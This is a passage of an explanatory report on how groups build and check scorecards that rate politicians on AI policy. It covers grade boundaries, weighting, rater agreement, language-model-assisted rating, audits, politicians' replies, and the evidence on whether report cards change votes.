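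Thin evidence also tends to produce extreme scores, because a senator with a single favourable item gets 100%. In OpenPolicy AI's ranking, Maggie Hassan and John Thune share first place with 100%, though the site reports only 66% and 60% confidence in those scores. Ron Wyden ranks lower with 87%, even though the site has 77% confidence in his score. Printing the confidence figure helps, but most readers will look at the ranking first. A group could instead rank only members with a minimum number of items and list everyone else separately.

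### Letter grades

Letters are easier to remember than numbers, but a group has to choose where each grade begins. AJP Action set these boundaries in 2024, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Grade | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 and above | 0.85 and above |
| B | 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| C | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| D | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| F | Below 0.59 | Below 0.50 |

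A Senate score of 0.77 had no grade, because the C range ended at 0.75 and the B range began at 0.79. A group can catch such gaps by running every possible score through its grading table before publishing. The published results also contradicted each other. One passage said that no Democratic senator had scored above a D, another said that four had received a B, and the 2026 edition named five senators who had received a B in 2024.

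When a scorecard has few items, the grade boundaries can produce odd results. Under the House boundaries, a member who casts ten votes and gets one wrong scores 0.90, an A. A member who misses two of the ten and gets one wrong scores 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875, a B. The second member gets a lower grade only because of the two absences, which the group had decided not to count. With only five votes, an A would require a perfect record.

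In 2026 AJP Action set separate grade boundaries for newcomers, who had not been in office for about half of the scored items, so that they could still earn high grades. But the newcomers' scale is in some ways stricter. A House member who served in both Congresses needs 20 of a possible 35 points for an A (57%), while a newcomer needs 13 of 19 (68%). A total of 0 earns the longer-serving member a C and the newcomer a D.

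Those grades are absolute, meaning they depend only on the member's own points, while relative grades also depend on other members' points. Bridge Grades' *Methodology (for 118th Congress)* describes a forced curve that gives the top half of each chamber an A or B and the bottom half a C or F. The newer code gives an A to members more than one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) above the average, a B to the rest of the top half, and an F to those more than one standard deviation below.

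Suppose an A requires a score more than one standard deviation above the average. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, the cutoff is 65, and a member with 66 gets an A. The next year, this member improves by 8 points to 74, but everyone else improves by 10. The cutoff rises to about 75, so the member's grade falls to a B even though their score rose. Grading members relative to each other may suit a group that can fund only ten candidates and needs to know who is best, but a voter who wants to know whether a senator supports binding AI standards needs an absolute grade.

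Relative grades also don't measure how well the legislature as a whole is doing, because a forced curve puts half of its members at the bottom every year. C4IP's grades are partly relative, and its explanation of the method doesn't give the grade boundaries. Yet C4IP's *The Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2026) reports that 342 of 531 members, or 64%, got a C or lower, and presents this as proof that Congress is failing on intellectual property. Congress may well be neglecting the subject, but the small number of members who sponsored bills is better evidence of that.

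The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sets its two smaller marks on a curve within each party, giving the top member of each party 100%. If the most active Democrat followed the Chamber's requests on 12 bills and the most active Republican on 25, both would get 100%, but a Republican who followed them on 12 would get much less than the Democrat. This encourages members to compete with colleagues in their own party, but voters can't use the marks to compare a Democrat with a Republican.

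### One total or several marks

A total, like an average of Newsweek's five categories, can hide the pattern a voter cares about. The rubric gives up to 2 marks each for binding standards, independent audits and state laws, so a politician who scores 2, 1 and 0 has the same total as one who scores 1, 1 and 1. The first wants the government to write strict rules and stop states from adding their own, while the second takes a middle position on all three.

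C4IP began to report patents and copyright separately in its third edition, and the results were nearly opposite. It judged 21 of 35 patent bills harmful, but 17 of 24 copyright bills helpful. A single grade for intellectual property would have hidden this difference. An AI scorecard that covers frontier models, chatbots and data centres is likely to have the same problem.

A total also depends on weights that someone could reasonably have set differently. In the table, Member A, from the earlier example, scores 75 for votes, 80 for leadership and 60 for bipartisanship. Member B scores 80 for votes, 40 for leadership and 50 for bipartisanship.

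| Weights for votes, leadership and bipartisanship | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 75 | 80 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 74 | 73 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 73 | 66 |

Member A leads if votes count for 80% of the score, and Member B leads if they count for 90%. The order changes at about 83% if the other two marks share the remainder equally. No evidence could show that 80% is right and 85% is wrong, so the group shouldn't claim that either member is better.

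A group that publishes a total should test how much every member's grade depends on the weights, and publish the results. It can recalculate the grades under four or five sets of weights that a fair-minded critic might prefer and print each member's range, for example "B (C to B)". A grade that stays the same under every set is worth quoting. If many grades change, the group would do better to publish the separate marks and drop the total.

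Bridge Grades did something like this when it chose its weights. It first set a range of weights for each kind of evidence, with actions counting more than words, and then searched within those ranges for weights that kept the results stable and did not disproportionately benefit one party. Testing for stability is sensible, but balancing the parties is harder to justify on AI, because if one party does support stricter rules, weights chosen to even out the scores would hide that difference.

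### Comparing years and chambers

A member's score can rise from one year to the next because the member changed, because the votes became easier, or because the scoring group changed its rules. AJP Action reported that the number of House members with an A grew from 4 in 2024 to 30 in 2026, and treated this as a sign that Congress was moving towards its side. Between those years, it replaced weighted percentages with points, added older votes and bills, and set new grade boundaries. Some of the growth is probably real, but the two numbers can't show how much.

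Even when the scoring rules stay the same, the votes being scored differ by year and chamber. Club for Growth warns that its House and Senate scores cannot be directly compared for this reason. Lifetime scores reduce these differences but don't remove them, and groups calculate them in different ways. If a member gets 5 of 10 votes right in one year and 27 of 30 in the next, Club for Growth averages the yearly scores of 50 and 90 to get 70. LCV pools the votes so that each counts equally, which gives 32 ÷ 40, or 80.

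Groseclose and colleagues, whose article first appeared in print in 1999, treat the problem like inflation. Economists use a price index to compare wages from different decades, and a similar index can put scores from different years on one scale. In their model, the score that a group publishes has three ingredients:

raw score = shift + stretch × member's position

The shift raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount, and the stretch pulls scores apart or squeezes them together. Both belong to the year and chamber, not to the member. The adjusted score reverses them:

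adjusted score = (raw score − shift) ÷ stretch

In this example, the first year is the base, with a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1. Two long-serving members score 20 and 70 that year, and 34 and 94 the next. If neither has changed, the gap between them grows from 50 points to 60 only because the votes are different, so the second year's stretch is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 and its shift is 34 − 1.2 × 20 = 10. A third member's score rises from 50 to 58, but the adjusted score for the second year is (58 − 10) ÷ 1.2 = 40, so this member has moved 10 points away from the group.

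The real calculation estimates the shifts and stretches from all members at once. Linking the two chambers requires people who have served in both. Applied to the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, the method shows that the average member of Congress became much more liberal between 1947 and 1994, and then more conservative. *Revisiting Adjusted ADA Scores for the U.S. Congress, 1947–2007* (2017) repeated the work and extended it to 2007. Groseclose and colleagues also used two earlier studies to show that using adjusted instead of raw scores could greatly change the conclusions.

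The method assumes that each member's position is stable on average over a career, although it can vary from year to year. Without that assumption, nobody could tell a change in the members from a change in the votes. The assumption has some support from Poole (1981), which tracked senators through interest group ratings from 1969 to 1978 and found that the large majority kept their positions. Senators facing election, however, tended to move and become more ambiguous.

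The assumption looks weak for AI. Dozens of members called for urgent action within a few days in September 2026. If many of them vote accordingly in 2027, the method would attribute much of their common movement to easier votes, because it assumes that members as a group stay where they were. It also needs enough votes each year to estimate a shift and a stretch, and Congress has not held that many on AI. A small organization can compare years more safely by repeating a few items word for word, such as a question about binding standards, and reporting how many members changed their answer.

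## Checking the ratings before and after publication

A scorecard can misjudge a politician because someone copied a date incorrectly, credited a quotation to the wrong person or read a criterion differently from a colleague. A group can catch many of these errors by rating a sample twice and by asking politicians to check their own entries. These checks matter more now that several scorecards on AI policy leave most of the research and rating to language models.

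### Scorecards made with language models

In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe rated members of Congress with two language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member takes artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people), how much they worry about a threat to humanity, and how much they focus on competition with China. Repeating the process would cost about $300.

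Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, and Roe left them off the charts instead of giving them zeros. Roe checked many of the quotations and found very few errors, but called the scores noisy. Some verdicts also rest on little evidence. Roe's list of about 20 members who take general AI seriously includes Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, despite "very limited public statements", and Dan Crenshaw of Texas, on the basis of a 2023 podcast.

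Amram built on Roe's work in November 2026 with the letter grades for concern about catastrophic risk. By Amram's count, 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress have an A or a B. Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly all the Senate grades and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable. Amram plans to update the site every week. A similar site, DConAI.org, covers more subjects and charts how support changes over time. Amram, who has a competing project, thinks its makers have done less human review.

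The companies that make these models have a stake in the results, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI's president fund rival super PAC networks. This doesn't show that either model favours its maker's allies, but a group can test for such bias at little expense by having another company's model mark the same statements and publishing the differences.

### What language models get right and wrong

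A scorer can give a model a politician's statements to rate, or give it only the name and ask where the politician stands. The second method is much less reliable. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) notes that answers based on a name alone measure how people perceive a politician more than what the politician has done. A reputation can also be out of date, which is a serious problem on AI because positions change quickly.

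*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models' memory of how much space Japanese and South Korean parties had given to various issues in their manifestos. The models correctly identified which of four parties stressed an issue most 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. But when they placed one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always choosing the lowest level. Once the prompt included the correct levels for all four parties, 96% of the models' placements were correct. That test was easy because the prompt contained the answer, but it shows that the models could use the scale when they had the facts.

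A letter grade also places a politician on a fixed scale, so a model working from memory might correctly rank Chris Van Hollen above Chuck Schumer on concern about catastrophic risk and still give both the wrong grade.

Language models rate political positions better when they are given the text. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models to place individual tweets or sentences on a political scale, then averaged the answers for each politician or document. The best models' results correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks such as expert coding and roll-call votes. However, a correlation mostly shows that the order is right, and it would not reveal whether a model had graded every senator one grade too high.

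Newer models make this kind of marking very cheap. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, had GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, decide whether tweets were about content moderation. It matched trained annotators on 91% of tweets from 2021 and 84% of those from 2023. Across seven such studies, its main tasks cost less than four cents per thousand decisions, so a group can spend nearly all its budget on human checking. The model's own confidence is a poor guide to which marks to check. When Luna compared political parties, 74% of its stated probabilities were below 1% or above 99%.

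Disagreement between models is more useful. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 text-marking tasks from political science with 13 models and three doctoral students. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest running several models and sending people the texts on which the models differ. The students were the paper's authors and had no training on the tasks, so an experienced team might outperform the models.

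Party labels can distort the ratings. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four language models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, first with no party label and then with each of four labels. Adding the Green Party's name made a model 14 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made it 17 points more likely to call the same statement negative. Human coders in an earlier experiment reacted only to these two parties' labels, but the models also reacted to the labels of parties near the centre.

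Those models are now old, but a newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to respond as hundreds of people reading posts by Spanish party leaders. Support for a post fell when the prompt named any of the three leaders as its author, and it fell almost twice as far for the radical-right leader, Santiago Abascal, as for the other two. This is weaker evidence about marking by a rubric, because the model was imitating readers, who do react to names.

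A group can reduce the problem by removing names, parties and states before a model sees a statement, but this won't always hide the speaker. Yeste and colleagues flagged 46% of the posts, even without names, as implausible for at least one of the three leaders, for example because the author spoke for the government. "The bill I introduced with Jay Obernolte" could only come from a few people. After the model marks a statement, a person should check the mark with the name and context restored, because some statements make no sense without them.

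The choice of model and instructions also affects the results. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites evidence that answers vary between repeated runs and when the prompt's wording changes slightly. This is a bigger problem when a group uses the marks to compare parties. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested thousands of hypotheses with 18 models and various prompts. Even the best models tested led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. By choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could have made a non-existent difference look statistically significant in 94% of cases. A group that wants to say which party worries more about AI should choose its model and prompt before it sees any results, and disclose every combination it tried.

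### Measuring agreement between raters

Before rating every candidate, a group can have two people independently rate the same sample. For example, both might read the same 100 statements and decide whether each one supports binding AI standards.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 50 | 10 |
| First rater: no | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 statements, but they would have agreed on many of them by luck. Each rater says yes to 60 statements. If they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said yes 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and no 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would have agreed on 52%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of inter-rater agreement, removes this chance agreement:

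kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The correction is larger when one answer is rare, as support for a specific AI policy often is. Suppose the raters both say yes to 2 statements and no to 88, and split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%, which is higher than before. But each says no to 93 of the 100 statements, so chance alone would produce 87% agreement, and kappa is only 0.23. The raters agree on only 2 of the 12 statements that at least one of them counted as support, and statements of support are the ones that earn marks. Nakamura and colleagues saw the same pattern in four of their tasks, where the students agreed on more than 85% of the texts but scored low after the correction for chance.

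They used Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows for more than two raters and for missing marks. It can also treat a disagreement between 0 and 2 marks as worse than one between 1 and 2, so it suits a rubric with several levels. Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite Krippendorff's standard, by which an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one below 0.67 is poor. The raters in the table, at 0.58, would need to agree more closely before their group published any ratings.

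They can start by reading the 20 statements they disagreed on. Perhaps one rater counted "we need guardrails now" as support for binding standards and the other did not. The group could then count a statement as support only if it mentions a law or a regulator with enforcement power. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the students' agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The students marked the same texts both times, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with them. For that reason, a group should test its new wording on fresh statements.

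The same calculation can compare a person with a model, as long as the person grades before seeing the model's grades. Amram reviewed grades that Claude had already given, which is a quick way to find mistakes. But a checker who has seen an A may be less likely to question it, so the number of grades left unchanged is weak evidence of how often Amram and Claude would have agreed if they had graded independently.

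High agreement doesn't prove that the marks are right. Two raters from the same advocacy group may share a blind spot, and so may several models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that models asked to vote on motions from three European parliaments clustered on the centre-left. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) used nine models to place Middle Eastern and North African parties and public figures on political scales. The models agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.86, but Gara warns that models trained on overlapping data can share a bias that no agreement statistic would detect.

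Gara's study also shows that agreement can stay high despite a clerical error. The first version attached 154 of one model's 961 ratings to the wrong parties. After Gara corrected this, alpha on ordered scores rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

### Auditing a sample

An audit can find such errors. The group picks finished ratings at random and traces each one back to its sources. The auditor checks that the politician said the words or cast the vote, that the date is right, that the evidence supports the rating, and that the politician hasn't since said something different. These checks would have caught the wrong dates on OpenPolicy AI's page about Jon Ossoff. If an entry is marked "no record", the auditor has to search again, because nothing in the entry would show that the model had missed a speech.

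Suppose a group audits 50 of its 435 House ratings and finds 5 wrong. The error rate in the sample is 10%, but the rate for the whole House could be quite different. The Wilson formula gives a plausible range:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of wrong ratings in the sample (0.10), n is the sample size (50), and z is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% range. The result is a range of 4% to 21%, or about 19 to 93 members. Even if the auditor had found no errors, the range would extend up to 7%, or 31 members. With 20 errors in a sample of 200, the range would be roughly 7% to 15%.

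If the 385 unchecked ratings have the same error rate, about 38 of them are also wrong, so the group should look for the cause of the 5 errors as well as correct them. If three of the errors came from joint press releases in which the model credited one member with another's words, someone can recheck every rating that relies on a joint press release. The group should then audit a new sample.

A total can be nearly accurate even when many individual grades are wrong. Suppose that 12 of the 120 House members with an A or B on Amram's site should have a grade below B, and that 16 of the other 315 should have an A or B. The correct total would be 124, close to the published 120, but 28 members would have the wrong grade. Those errors might not matter to someone counting potential votes for a bill, but they would matter to voters in those 28 districts.

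The auditor should also compare errors between the parties. If they mostly lower one party's grades, the scorecard is biased even if the overall error rate is small. But a small sample can't establish this. With 25 members from each party, four errors in one and one in the other could easily be chance.

### Letting politicians reply

Politicians and their staff often know their record better than any auditor. The best evidence on what happens when a scorer asks them is the database Anusha Mathur compiled for NOTUS in June 2026. Mathur used public statements and bills to sort 256 members of Congress into "critical", "positive" and "mixed" on AI, then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so fewer than one in five responded.

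The objections came almost entirely from Democrats. Communications staff sent anxious messages saying that "critical" was too simple and that their boss had a nuanced view. Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" category. Only one Democrat in the "positive" group objected, and the only Republican office to request a change said its boss was very positive, not mixed.

These changes affected the main finding by making Democrats look more divided than Republicans. NOTUS reported that nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. A dozen members are about 9% of the 134 Democrats in the database, so before the replies the critical share must also have been close to 70%, and the two parties would have looked equally united.

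It isn't clear that the original marks were wrong. Mathur had marked Dave Min, a Democratic congressman from California, as critical after he said at a public event that without a proper response to AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". Min's office then sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and said Congress must also address safety and the effects on workers, and Mathur moved him to "mixed". But the two statements are consistent, since both call for action on the effects of AI without naming a policy. Min's office, which wanted to avoid the "critical" label, wrote the second in a milder tone.

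The staff had a point about the categories, which are as ambiguous as Newsweek's scale from sceptic to booster. A criterion about a specific policy, such as binding standards, would have avoided the argument, and neither of Min's statements would have earned a mark on it. But at least in Min's case, the replies also let a politician soften the record.

Changing ratings only for politicians who object is unfair to the others. Mathur wrote that no Republican interviewed opposed all regulation. By the standard that moved Min to "mixed", some of the Republicans rated "positive" might belong there too, but their offices had no reason to ask for a change. If a reply persuades a group to read a criterion differently, the group should apply the new reading to every similar record, whether or not the politician replied.

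The group also needs a rule for replies before the first one arrives. It could be as follows:

| What the office sends | What the group does |
|---|---|
| Proof that a quotation, date or vote is wrong | Corrects the mark |
| An earlier vote, bill or statement that the scorer missed | Adds it and marks the record again |
| An argument that the scorer misapplied a criterion | Asks someone who hasn't seen the mark to decide |
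| A new statement of the politician's position | Adds it with its date and keeps the old item |
| A complaint that the grade lacks nuance | Prints the complaint and keeps the mark |

Emailing a scorer usually carries less political risk than speaking publicly, so an emailed statement shouldn't replace a public remark. Under this rule, Min's entry would show the remark from the event, followed by the later statement and a note that Min's office sent it after seeing the label. Readers could then decide which better reflects Min's view.

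Every politician should get the same notice, perhaps two weeks, along with the evidence and draft mark for their own entry. The group should say in the letter that it may print the reply. This discourages private lobbying of the kind that may have influenced Stand With Crypto's grades. It also helps keep the exchange to facts, which lowers the legal risk of coordinating with a campaign. The group shouldn't treat silence as consent, since more than 200 of the members in Mathur's database never replied, and many of them may not have read the email.

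### What to publish

The group should print beside each mark the source link, the words or vote that decided it, and the dates. Roe released the quotations, Claude's notes on every member and the code. OpenPolicy AI promises that every score "traces back to a specific vote or quote", but its accountability scores of 50 do not.

The group should also send its saved copies of the sources to anyone who disputes a mark. If a language model did the marking, the group should publish the model's name and version, the full prompt and the model's original answers. Companies retire old models, and after that nobody can repeat the test.

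The rubric needs a version number and a date, and old versions should stay online. If a senator's grade falls from B to C because the group redefined "independent audit", readers should be able to see that the senator did nothing new. After regrading everyone under the new rubric, the group can show the old and new grades together for a while.

Gara's correction is a good model for a log. The note at the start of the second version gives the number of misplaced ratings, their cause (an import error), and the main figures that changed, including the number of parties covered, which fell from 89 to 80. A scorecard's log entry might read: "14 October: binding standards mark changed from 2 to 0. We had credited the member with a colleague's statement. The member's office told us about the error." The group should log changes in the same way whether they help its friends or its opponents. It should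 also announce a correction wherever it announced the original grade, and withdraw any advertisement that still shows that grade.

Finally, the publisher should name the scorecard's main funders and say whether they also spend money on elections. It should also list the people who decide the marks and any paid work they do for parties, campaigns or AI companies. An individual such as Roe, who paid for the models personally, can disclose this in a sentence. A group whose donors want to stay anonymous can at least say how much of its money comes from the AI industry.

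## Whether scorecards change how people vote

Voters respond when they learn how their representative voted on an issue, but a rating alone often misleads them. The largest set of trials of report cards on politicians found almost no effect on votes. None of this research concerns AI, so any lesson for AI scorecards is an inference.

### How voters read a rating

In theory, a rating is useful even to people who disagree with the group that issued it. A supporter of gun control who sees that the NRA gave a legislator an A should like that legislator less. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, tested whether people reason this way, using real groups and the participants' own members of Congress.

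They first checked whether people know what the groups stand for. In October 2017 they asked 3,178 Americans to place two groups, drawn at random from 45 of the biggest in campaign finance, on a scale from liberal to conservative. About 40% of the answers were "don't know" and another 15% were the midpoint. The remaining answers tended to match the participant's own politics. Liberals were more likely to call a conservative group liberal or moderate than to call it conservative, and conservatives made the same mistake about liberal groups.

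Two experiments followed, in 2018 and 2020, each with a national sample of nearly 4,000. Participants said how they would vote on eight or nine bills and saw the name and party of their House member. A quarter of the 2018 sample and all of the 2020 sample also saw the score, out of 100, that one group had given that member. Then everyone guessed how the member had voted on the bills. For example, a participant might see an LCV score and then guess the member's vote on a bill to allow pesticide spraying near waterways without a permit.

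The scores hardly helped people guess votes correctly. In 2018, people who saw no score guessed 68% of the votes correctly, and seeing a relevant score lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2020, seeing a relevant score raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Almost all of that gain came from the scores of one group, the Human Rights Campaign, which works on LGBT rights.

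But seeing a score above 50, rather than a lower one, raised participants' support for their member by 0.15 standard deviations. For comparison, Democrats and Republicans differ by about 1 standard deviation when they judge the same party's members. The increase did not depend on whether the group shared the participant's views. Broockman and colleagues attribute this to people assuming that an unfamiliar group wants what they want, and so taking any high score as good news.

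AI groups are particularly likely to cause this mistake because many have uninformative names. A voter can't tell from the names "Leading the Future" and "Public First" which group wants stricter rules. Stating a group's aims on a methodology page won't help much, because few readers will look there. Candidates who advertise a good grade may leave out the group's aims.

These were surveys, and Broockman and colleagues say it is still unclear how often people make this mistake in real campaigns. Voters may look up ratings from groups they already know, and rival campaigns may correct false impressions. Earlier experiments suggest that people draw the right conclusion once they learn something about the group. For a separate project, the researchers showed some participants the member's actual votes instead of a score, and this had very large effects on support. The participants evidently cared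 about the issues but couldn't learn what they needed to know from the scores.

### Voters and roll-call votes

Ansolabehere and Jones (2010), in *Constituents' responses to congressional roll call voting*, studied whether voters know how their representatives vote and whether they care. They used two national surveys that asked people how they would vote on important bills and how they thought their representative had voted. Nearly everyone had a preference, most had a belief about the representative's vote, and these beliefs affected their opinion of the representative. People may assume that a politician they like agrees with them, so Ansolabehere and Jones used the actual votes to isolate the part of people's beliefs that came from what the representative had done.

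In an earlier working paper, *Constituents’ Policy Perceptions and Approval of their Members of Congress* (2006), the same two researchers surveyed 1,200 people about three House votes. Between 30% and 47% correctly identified their member's vote, depending on the bill. Most people inferred the vote from the member's party. They also estimated that opinions of members would have changed only slightly if everyone had known the votes.

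On AI, party is a poorer guide to how legislators vote, so voters may have more to learn from a scorecard. In *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, Dancey and Sheagley (2013) examined what people knew about their senators' positions in seven prominent Senate votes. Politically interested people were the most likely to be right when their senator voted with the party, and the most likely to be wrong when the senator broke with it. Someone who follows politics closely might therefore wrongly assume that Marsha Blackburn, as a Republican, supported the moratorium on state AI laws to the end.

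The largest study of this kind is by Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, in *Congressional Representation*, and covers 44 House votes between 2006 and 2018. For the average vote, about two in five people were unsure what their member had done, and correct beliefs were roughly twice as common as wrong ones. The study included two experiments:

- In 2009, researchers told some of 5,700 participants how their representative had really voted on two major bills.
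- In 2018, they told 2,000 participants that their representative had voted yes or no on four bills, choosing the answers at random, and afterwards explained that the information was not real.

In both experiments, learning that their representative agreed with them raised people's approval of the representative by about 10 percentage points, and learning of a disagreement lowered it by as much. In the 2009 experiment, this effect was slightly larger than that of learning the representative's party. People in that experiment who already knew how their representative had voted didn't change their minds, as one would expect if the information itself caused the effect.

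An effect of this size on individuals can still be almost invisible in an election result, because a vote that pleases some constituents annoys others. Suppose a vote for a bill improves a member's margin by 20 points among the bill's supporters and worsens it by 20 points among its opponents. In a district that supports the bill by 60% to 40%, the member gains

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points of margin

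or about 2 points of vote share. If the district supported the bill by 80% to 20%, the gain would be 12 points of margin. A scorecard is therefore more likely to affect an election if it covers a question on which local opinion is lopsided. Data centres may be such a question in some places, judging by the ballot measures of November 2026.

However, those measures concerned only data centres. In a race for Congress, a voter who opposes a data centre may still choose by party or by the cost of living. The evidence is divided on how much an issue must matter to voters before they act on it. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki found similar effects for the most prominent issues and the others, but all 44 votes they studied were on major legislation. By contrast, LegBranch's *Do roll call votes influence member reelection prospects?* reports on a survey of more than 30,000 people that found little relationship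 between House members' votes on several prominent bills, their constituents' preferences, and support for the incumbent. The main exception was the 2010 health care law, one of the most heavily debated bills in decades.

Even in that case, voters may have been reacting to more than the health care law. Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues (2012), in *One Vote Out of Step?*, found that Democrats who supported it lost votes in 2010, apparently because constituents came to see them as more liberal in general. Similarly, a well-known vote on AI could lead people with no opinion on the bill to see a politician differently, for instance as a friend of big technology companies.

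### Report cards in Delhi

Surveys can't show whether people vote differently after reading a scorecard, so some researchers have distributed report cards before real elections. *Do Informed Voters Make Better Choices?* (Banerjee, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in the slums of Delhi before the state election of November 2008. The researchers chose ten constituencies and picked 20 polling stations at random in each. Households around these 200 stations received a free newspaper with a report card on their legislator, while those around 575 other stations received nothing.

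The report card listed the legislator's attendance in the legislature and on local oversight committees, and spending from a discretionary development fund. It also compared the legislator's wealth, education and criminal charges with those of the two main challengers. A few days earlier, workers from local organisations had delivered a pamphlet explaining what legislators do and encouraging people to use the report card. They also held public readings, which drew an average of 34 people from an area with about 1,000 voters.

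Turnout rose from 57.5% to 59.5%. The average incumbent's vote share did not change, but the best-performing incumbent's share was 6.9% higher in the areas that received the newspaper than elsewhere in the same constituency. Incumbents with poor records or better-qualified challengers lost votes. Among the 61 polling stations with observers, the share where they noticed cash payments for votes was 19 percentage points lower in the areas with report cards.

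Voters ignored attendance in the legislature but rewarded incumbents who attended the committees that oversee the police and the shops selling subsidised food. An incumbent who had attended both committees gained over seven points compared with one who had attended neither. Voters also compared the incumbent with a neighbouring legislator, whose report card the newspaper printed beside the incumbent's. Incumbents did worse if the neighbouring legislator had attended more committee meetings.

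Banerjee and colleagues estimate that two of the ten seats would have changed hands if every voter in the constituency had received the report card. This is the most uncertain of their claims. Every comparison between good and bad incumbents rests on ten people, nine of them from the same party, and the report card included many measures of performance on which they might differ by chance.

### Six trials with almost no effect

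A later project, Metaketa I, tried to avoid relying on one striking study. Its research teams agreed on a common design for seven trials, registered their analysis plans before seeing any data, and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. A trial in India fell through, but the other six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, covered 24,007 people. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the combined results.

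In the two months before an election, each team gave individual voters a flyer, text message or video about how their politicians had performed. The topics ranged from attendance in Benin's parliament to financial irregularities in Brazilian towns. In every trial except Mexico's, researchers first asked people what they believed, so they could separate good news from bad. If a voter in Benin thought a legislator took part in sessions less than most colleagues, and the flyer showed the legislator took part more, that counted as good news.

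| | Change in votes for the incumbent | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who got good news | +0.62 points | −1.95 to +3.19 |
| Voters who got bad news | +0.36 points | −2.80 to +3.51 |

Both effects are close to zero, and the second is in the opposite direction from what was expected. The researchers also ran the analysis in 18,886 ways, and fewer than 1% of the results on vote choice were statistically significant. The trials can't rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points, which would matter in a close race, but they make a large effect unlikely.

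Prior knowledge can't explain the result, because voters' earlier beliefs had almost no relationship to how politicians had performed (a correlation of 0.05). In some of the trials, many people didn't understand the information. More importantly, the information did not change the average voter's view of how honest or hard-working the politicians were, so voters had little reason to change their votes.

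### Why Delhi was different

Neither the Delhi report cards nor the information tested in Metaketa I changed the average incumbent's vote share. The results differ on whether good incumbents gain votes and bad ones lose them. Metaketa I tested for this effect by separating good news from bad and did not find it. Several differences in design might explain why the results differ.

| | Delhi | Metaketa I |
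|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two main challengers and a neighbouring legislator | Politicians elsewhere in the region or country |
| Delivery | Newspapers for the whole neighbourhood, a pamphlet and public readings | Flyers, texts or videos for individuals |
| Timing | About ten days before the election | Up to two months before |
| Voters' earlier beliefs | Not measured | Measured in five of the six trials |

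The most promising explanation is how voters received the information. In Delhi, neighbours all received the same newspaper and could discuss it. Three of the Metaketa teams also presented the information in public, and together their trials found that good news had a large effect but bad news did not. Most of that effect came from a single trial, so Dunning and colleagues recommend testing it again. In Benin, the information had more effect when researchers also explained why a legislator's work mattered, as the Delhi pamphlet had done.

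The content of the information may also have mattered. Delhi's voters used facts about food shops and the police, which affect slum residents every week, and could see how the incumbent compared with the challengers. Voters who learn that a mayor's accounts are worse than the national average still don't know whether the challenger would be any better.

We also don't know how the Delhi report cards compared with what people expected. A poor record won't lose an incumbent votes if voters expected worse. Differences in expectations might explain why individual trials had different results, but Metaketa I measured expectations and still found no effect.

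Chance may also be part of the answer. Metaketa I deserves more weight because it covered many more politicians and its analysis was fixed in advance. The Delhi study shows that a report card might work under favourable conditions, but a group planning its budget should assume a small effect. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, a scorecard reaches 30,000 of them, and 3% of those readers switch to the other candidate. Even in this optimistic case, only 900 votes would switch, which would change the margin by 0.6 percentage points.

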